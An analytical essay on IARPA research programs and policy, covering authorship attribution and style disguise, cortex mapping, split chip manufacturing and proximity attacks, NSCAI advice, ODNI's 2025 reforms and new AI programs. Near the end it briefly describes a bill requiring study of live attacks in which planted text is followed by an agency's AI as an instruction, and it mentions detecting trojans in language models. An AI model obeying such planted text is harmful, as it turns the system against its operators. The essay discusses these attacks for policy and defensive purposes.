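HIATUS aims to identify who wrote a text. IARPA wanted the technology to trace online influence campaigns, fight human trafficking and find counterintelligence risks. It also wanted software that disguises the writing style of people who would be in danger if identified. The program began in late 2022 and, according to IARPA, was to run for 45 months.

IARPA's call for proposals, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), required every team to build three connected parts. An encoder turns each text into a point in a "style space", where texts by the same author should lie close together. An attribution system uses those points to decide whether two texts share an author. A privacy system rewrites a text to keep its meaning but move it away from the author's other writing in that space.

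The encoder's main difficulty is separating style from subject. If somebody writes only about fishing, a system that finds their posts by looking for fishing terms will fail when the same person writes about politics. To test for this, IARPA's design had contracted authors write for collections from different sources, such as hobby forums, and hid their texts among those already there. The first test set was to include about 200 of these authors and at least 20 collections.

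The tests were to become much harder as the program went on:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each sample | over 700 words | 100–200 words | 20–30 words |
| Samples per author | 1–3 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Languages | English | English and one other | English and three others |

The larger number of samples in Phase 3 doesn't make up for how short they are. Nine samples of 30 words total 270 words, less than half the length of a single Phase 1 sample.

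IARPA scored the encoder by how often another text by the same author ranked first, or in the top eight, in the search results. For attribution, it used a measure common in face recognition, the share of true matches a system accepts at a given false-accept rate. In a collection of 100,000 texts, a false-accept rate of 1% means accepting about 1,000 texts by the wrong people. That may be a useful shortlist for an analyst with time to read it, but it would be very weak evidence against any one writer.

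The privacy systems had to fool rival teams' attribution systems, which is a better test than fooling one's own. Human judges also checked whether the rewritten text was fluent and kept its meaning. No test of this kind can guarantee that a disguised text will stay anonymous, because someone can save it today and run a stronger attribution system on it in five years, when its author can no longer change it.

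*Keep It Private* (2024), a HIATUS-funded paper on disguising who wrote an online text, shows how far a single result can be from the program's goals. Its method needs only texts labeled by author, so it should be fairly easy to apply to new material. But the main evaluation used two English datasets of short to medium-length texts and covered only automatic attribution, so a forensic linguist might still recognize the writer.

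### Explanations and AI-written text

IARPA also wanted the systems to explain their decisions. The usual explanation highlights the words that most influenced a decision, but this doesn't tell an analyst which habits of grammar or phrasing the author has. In the call, IARPA suggested testing explanations by asking people to reorder a system's top results using only the explanations, then comparing their accuracy with that of the original ranking. Good performance would show that the explanations contain useful information, but it wouldn't prove that they describe how the system reached its decision.

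*XAM* (2025) describes another test, in which participants see a mystery author, three candidates, the model's choice and an explanation, then decide whether the model is right and say how confident they are. The study compares an interactive tool with fixed explanations and uses confidence as a sign of whether the explanations helped. This is risky because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can also raise confidence. Counting how many of the model's errors people catch would be more informative.

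Explanations also don't settle the ethical problem. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), another HIATUS-funded paper, acknowledges that attribution can reveal who wrote something online and suggests that explanations can help users recognize baseless predictions. This offers some protection to people who are wrongly identified, but a dissident would still be exposed if the system's attribution were correct.

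The call came out nine months before ChatGPT, but the first test set was already to include about 200 machine authors alongside the human writers, and the encoder had to tell the two groups apart. The line between them has since become less clear, because a person can write a draft and have a chatbot polish it, which may remove many of the habits that attribution depends on. Chatbots also make it easy for anyone to disguise their writing, including the people behind the influence campaigns that IARPA wanted to trace. HIATUS was still funding research on this problem in 2026, when *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* addressed attribution in the era of generative AI.

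In its call for HIATUS, IARPA set target scores for attribution in advance, but it left the testers and the competing teams to work out during the first phase how to measure explanations. That was understandable because no accepted measure existed, but it gave the teams a say in how IARPA would judge them.

### A cubic millimeter of mouse brain

MICrONS, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, aimed to map a piece of cortex in enough detail to show how its neurons work together, and to use the findings to improve machine learning. The mapping succeeded, and its scale makes the program one of IARPA's clearest scientific achievements.

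The researchers modified a mouse's neurons to fluoresce when active. They showed the mouse natural and artificial videos while it was awake on a treadmill, and recorded its visual cortex in 14 scans. They then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. AI traced the cells through the images, and people corrected some of the tracing. The researchers matched the cells in the recordings to those in the reconstruction, so for many neurons they knew both what made the cell fire and how it was wired.

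The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025 as *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The dataset contains activity recordings from about 75,000 neurons and a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. About 84,000 of the reconstructed cells are neurons, according to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2025). According to MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site, the block of tissue measured 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimeters, just over a cubic millimeter, and was 400 times larger than the one in the project's earlier release.

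The map comes from one mouse, and people proofread only a subset of the neurons in it, so it isn't a complete, fully checked wiring diagram. The data are public, so other scientists can correct the map and test their own ideas on it. That counts as adoption by researchers, but not by an intelligence agency.

The evidence that MICrONS improved machine learning is much weaker, though AI certainly helped the neuroscience. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a companion paper, describes a neural network that learned to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to arbitrary images and videos. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, researchers used such a model to connect what neurons do with their anatomy. This work could eventually help AI, since researchers could look for better designs in a good model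 of the cortex.

But if MICrONS had met this aim, it should be able to show an AI system that copies some feature of the cortex and beats a comparable system without it, given the same data and computing power. The findings listed in the main *Nature* paper's abstract are instead about types of cells, how neurons combine visual information and which neurons connect to each other. Meanwhile, AI advanced rapidly by another route, and Reese and colleagues credit much of the recent progress to the transformer, a network design that dates from 2017, eight years before the map came out. MICrONS therefore looks like a success in neuroscience that has not yet delivered the machine intelligence in its name.

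### Chips from two factories

IARPA launched Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) in 2011 to address the hardware version of TrojAI's problem. The most advanced chip factories, or foundries, were commercial and often overseas. A foundry that receives a complete design can copy it or add a hidden function. A trusted foundry in the United States would reduce that risk, but building one to match the best commercial plants would be extremely expensive.

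IARPA's answer was split manufacturing. A chip has layers of metal wiring above a layer of transistors. Under the plan in IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011), an outside foundry would make the lower part with its best technology, and a secure American facility would add the remaining wiring. The outside foundry would use 15 to 25 masks, the stencils that pattern each layer, and the American facility 1 to 8. In practice, the outside foundry usually also makes the lowest few wiring layers, because these have the finest lines and need the best equipment.

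The outside foundry is meant to see the components but not how they connect. If the missing wiring joins 20 loose ends on one side to 20 on the other, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to pair them, which is too many to try.

An attacker doesn't need to try them all, though. Chip design software puts connected components close together, because short wires are faster and use less power. A loose end therefore probably belongs with one nearby, so the attacker can start by matching the closest pairs, which is known as a proximity attack. Its success also depends on the attacker's goal. Getting 950 of a chip's 1,000 hidden connections right may not be enough to make a working copy, but an attacker who wants to sabotage the chip may only need to locate one important circuit and work out the few connections around it.

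One defense is to make the split lower down, so that the outside foundry sees less of the wiring. A 2014 paper from an IEEE symposium on hardware security, whose abstract SemiWiki reprints, found that splitting after the first metal layer was secure and had almost no effect on speed or chip area. The work included working test chips, which are better evidence than a simulation, but they were made with a 130-nanometer process that was already more than a decade old. The most advanced chips have much finer lower wiring, and a trusted foundry able to add it would need some of the expensive equipment that split manufacturing was meant to avoid.

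Designers can also keep the split higher and mislead the attacker, for example by moving connected components apart or rearranging the loose ends so that the closest match is often wrong. The outside foundry still makes the difficult layers, but the wires are longer, which slows the chip and increases its power use. The defense also has to work against attackers who use clues other than distance, such as the direction an unfinished wire points.

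## How large IARPA's role should be, and what it should fund

By early 2020, IARPA's microelectronics programs TIC and RAVEN had ended, and the agency had nothing under way on advanced chip design. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) called this a "notable gap" and suggested a way to fill it. Congress had created NSCAI as a temporary commission to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA until 2018, was a member.

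### What NSCAI wanted

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) proposed that Congress give IARPA $20 million for a pilot prize challenge on AI hardware. Contestants might develop secure libraries for chip-design software or shorten the time it takes to turn an algorithm into a custom chip. NSCAI pointed to IARPA's record in microelectronics and prize challenges. A prize can attract people who would never bid for a government contract, but they usually have to pay for their own work until they win, which is a serious obstacle in a field as expensive as chip design.

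The $20 million for IARPA was also small, less than a typical unclassified IARPA program costs over its full run. In the same document, NSCAI wanted $500 million for DARPA's main chip research initiative, which was spending $250–300 million a year. It also wanted roughly $1 billion in extra AI funding, mostly for civilian science agencies. IARPA would get no share of that, and its $20 million would come out of existing defense budgets. NSCAI seems to have seen the agency as useful for one neglected problem rather than as a main sponsor of AI research. The published budget doesn't show whether IARPA received the money, because Congress puts intelligence amounts in a classified schedule.

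NSCAI also backed a much bigger project at ODNI, which was considering a partnership with an American chip company to build a factory that would use split manufacturing, the idea behind TIC, for sensitive chips. NSCAI asked for a site survey that would produce a cost estimate within 12 to 18 months. NSCAI estimated that a cutting-edge factory for the government alone would cost about $20 billion. A shared factory would be a far more important use of split manufacturing than anything a $20 million prize was likely to produce.

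Other recommendations concerned the whole intelligence community or the whole government. NSCAI's final report, from March 2021, called for the Defense Department and the intelligence community to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). It also recommended that the intelligence agencies try to automate many tasks fully by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The main figure reported by The Washington Times (2021) was $40 billion in government spending as a "modest down payment". These recommendations did not set a budget for IARPA, and an agency could become "AI-ready" without any new research, mostly by buying software, training staff and organizing its data.

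NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) is more useful for deciding what IARPA should fund, although NSCAI deliberately attached no dollar figures to its priorities. It recommended that the government concentrate on national security problems "that the commercial sector may not have incentive to prioritize", such as algorithms that learn from very little labeled data, defenses against attacks on AI systems, and better ways to establish that a system works. NSCAI also complained that the agencies were slow to adopt what companies had already built. ODNI's reforms since 2025 fit that complaint much better than they fit the advice about research.

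### What ODNI 2.0 changed

On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced "ODNI 2.0". The plan would cut the office's staff by nearly half and its budget by more than $700 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025). Reaction in Congress split along party lines. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the plan for returning ODNI to its original size and mission, as Marshall Independent's *Gabbard slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million* (2025) reported.

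According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reform, Gabbard told IARPA to invest in "actionable solutions" to near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to the intelligence community's work. This came close to reversing IARPA's original mission. Gabbard also eliminated ODNI's long-range forecasting group, the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which she accused of pushing a political agenda.

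ODNI gave no savings figure for IARPA, which could have lost a great deal of money or very little. For other changes, ODNI estimated annual savings of about $40 million from closing the National Intelligence University, $29 million from shrinking a center on weapons proliferation and biosecurity, $10 million from one on cyber threats and $7 million from one on foreign influence. These add up to $86 million, about an eighth of the promised total.

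The agency's calls for proposals are weak evidence that it stopped starting long programs after Gabbard's announcement. In May 2026 the latest BAA in IARPA's news list was nine months old. It was for End-Gen, a program on wireless signals, and was dated eight days before the announcement. The previous BAA on the list dated from October 2024, so a gap of nine months was not unusual.

### Five programs under a different kind of agreement

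The clearest result of the new policy is the Emerging Technology Accelerator. More than 550 people came to its proposers' day in Maryland in January 2026, according to IARPA, and in April the agency launched five programs under it. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes their aims:

| Program | What IARPA wants |
| --- | --- |
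| ARCADE | An AI assistant that reads schematics and datasheets and helps engineers choose components and design circuits faster |
| COSMIC | Models of places that combine commercial satellite data with public location data, and an AI agent that uses them to answer intelligence questions |
| DECIPHER | Software that detects slang, jargon and coded language, explains it in context and tracks how its meaning changes |
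| LocUS | Ways to work out where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images, even without location data in the file |
| MOVES | Video analysis that helps assess neurological conditions remotely |

MOVES has obvious medical uses, but an intelligence agency might also want to know whether a foreign leader has Parkinson's disease.

IARPA is using other transaction agreements for all five. A BAA usually leads to a contract or grant under standard federal rules, which can require special accounting and fixed terms on intellectual property. In an other transaction agreement, the government and the company can negotiate most of these terms. This makes the work more attractive to a software firm that has never sold to the government and doesn't want to change its accounting for one customer. According to Smith, IARPA also expects faster awards and more freedom to revise a prototype as the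 work goes on.

A project qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants from outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

Under the first condition, a large defense company can still lead a project if it brings in a suitable partner. The agreements therefore make it easier for newcomers to take part without excluding the usual contractors.

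The added flexibility could make the results harder to judge. IARPA can write fixed targets and blind tests into an other transaction agreement, as it does with a BAA, but it will face some temptation not to. If the agency and a company revise a prototype and its goals together, it will be hard to tell whether the final version met a target that IARPA set in advance.

Some of the five programs should be easy to test. For LocUS, the testers can hold back a set of videos whose locations they know. For DECIPHER, they can use terms that entered a language after the teams submitted their systems. MOVES is harder to test because the testers need patients with confirmed diagnoses, and clinic footage may look nothing like footage of a speech. COSMIC may be the hardest, since many intelligence questions have no agreed answer to score against, so a good demonstration could easily take the place of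 a test.

The programs in this group are also "near-term" in quite different senses. ARCADE and COSMIC mostly combine existing data and AI methods. LocUS and MOVES look more like ordinary IARPA research with a shorter deadline, and it would not be very surprising if either failed.

### A marketplace run by a research agency

In July 2026 IARPA launched the Solutions Marketplace, a website where companies offer technology to the intelligence agencies. Jack Cooper, then acting deputy director, said the agency "had to create a new, streamlined pathway for industry partners" (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*).

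A company submits its offer to the IARPA Solutions Marketplace once. If the offer passes vetting, it becomes "ready to award", and any participating agency can move toward a contract without starting a new procurement. Several agencies can buy from the same submission. The marketplace takes submissions on a rolling basis until July 31, 2027, with a special focus on cybersecurity and AI security (Host, 2026, *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*).

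Running a marketplace is a new kind of job for IARPA, whose leaders once gave up the agencies' prediction market because they considered it too mature for a research agency. The marketplace could make IARPA more important even if its own budget shrinks, because the agencies can spend their money through it. Russell Miller, the director, told Smith that IARPA was becoming the entry point for the intelligence community's technology requirements. People outside the agency have wanted something similar. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence community technology reform*, for instance, argues for a single technology hub to speed up buying.

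The risk is that buyers will mistake vetting for testing. A reviewer can establish from a submission that a company exists, that its product suits a need and that the price is reasonable. Only a hidden test can show whether the product works on new data, and one good score isn't enough. A vendor could honestly advertise a perfect score for any of TrojAI's four top language-model detectors, including those that later did worse.

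### What the Senate committee would ask of IARPA

While ODNI was pushing IARPA toward products, Cotton's Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposed two new research tasks for the agency in sections 707 and 708 of S. 4615, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Cotton reported the bill on May 20, 2026, and it went onto the Senate calendar. Neither chamber had passed it at that stage. Congress passed the 2025 version of this annual act as part of a larger law, and individual sections can change or disappear in that process.

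Section 707 of the bill would have IARPA study how the agencies' own use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which a confrontation gets worse without either side intending it. For example, an image classifier might label fuel trucks as missile launchers, and an analyst with ten minutes to report might have no time to check. The bill lists several such situations, including automated processing of imagery and intercepted signals, failures to tell civilians from authorized targets, and analysis that neglects other explanations. IARPA would have to simulate some of them, find where miscalculation is most likely, and propose remedies or identify the problems that still need them.

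Section 708 covers attacks in which a hostile AI system interacts directly with the intelligence community's own systems. Unlike a trojan, such an attack could happen live. For instance, an intruder's system could plant text that an agency's AI then follows as an instruction. IARPA would run experiments with frontier models in closed test environments. It would have to consider foreign governments as well as criminals using commercial AI tools to find weaknesses and organize attacks.

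The deadlines are short. IARPA would have to begin both studies within 90 days of the bill becoming law and brief Congress within 180 days, or sooner if it finished early. If it started on the last permitted day, it would have about three months before the briefing, and even a seedling takes at least nine. Three months is enough to run war games and try known attacks on existing models, but not to develop a new defense and have an outside team test it. Both sections also depend on available funds and specify no amount.

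Section 704 of the same bill would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center offer a test environment to outside researchers and, at cost, to other federal agencies. IARPA could presumably use it for the second study. Section 303 would shut down the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, so IARPA would have one less competitor for new technology from companies.

### Buying tools or funding long research

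IARPA's own history provides some of the best evidence for Gabbard's policy. ACE found a better way to forecast, and the agencies barely used it. Aaron Lukas, ODNI's second-in-command, told Smith that the new programs would help by "bridging the technical gap between emerging solutions and successful application". The government also has good reason to look outside first. The National Academies' *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem* points out that companies now lead the government in many areas, and that the government often has no better access to their technology than ordinary consumers or foreign adversaries do. It also warns that rivals could surprise the United States if the agencies remain slow to use outside advances. It makes little sense to spend five years and $40 million developing a competitor to a good product that is already on sale.

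The Solutions Marketplace may speed up purchases, but an agency can still take a year or more to approve a product for its own network. NSCAI blamed delays in using AI almost entirely on policy and process. In its example, an application takes two weeks to build, but permission to share the data could take more than six months, permission to run the application on an existing network another six months to a year, and software updates several months more.

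The main argument for IARPA doing long-term research is the same as when it was created, that hardly anyone else in the intelligence community has that job. If IARPA also works on current needs, it adds to work the community already does. Companies won't always do the long-term research either. NSCAI noted that the agencies need AI systems more robust than those commonly on the market, and that very little AI research went into defending systems against attack. In its 2020 recommendations, it raised a similar concern about chips, that firms might see no short-term interest in the basic research behind later advances.

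Gabbard's objection that long-term ideas "may or may not be relevant" is true, but it applies to all risky research. Matheny worried that IARPA's portfolio was too safe, and the director's six-month reviews already limit waste. The objection is stronger against MICrONS, which produced excellent neuroscience but no clear gain for intelligence work. A science agency could reasonably have funded the project instead.

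Whether a company would build something anyway is therefore a better test of what IARPA should fund than how soon it will be ready. ARCADE looks doubtful by that standard, because every electronics firm is a potential customer for an AI design assistant. Detecting trojans in large models is a stronger candidate, since TrojAI left much of that work unfinished. The questions in sections 707 and 708 are also stronger candidates, because no company makes money by working out how American intelligence software might accidentally start a war, and the agencies that use the software have some reason not to investigate the question too closely.

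Independent testing is worth paying for under either policy, though it is expensive and will be an obvious target for anyone trying to save time and money. An agency buying a finished product needs a hidden test at least as much as one funding research, because it may use the product within months. IARPA already knows how to build such tests for some products. It could require any company selling a trojan detector on the marketplace to run it first on hidden models like those NIST built for TrojAI, and show the scores to every buyer.
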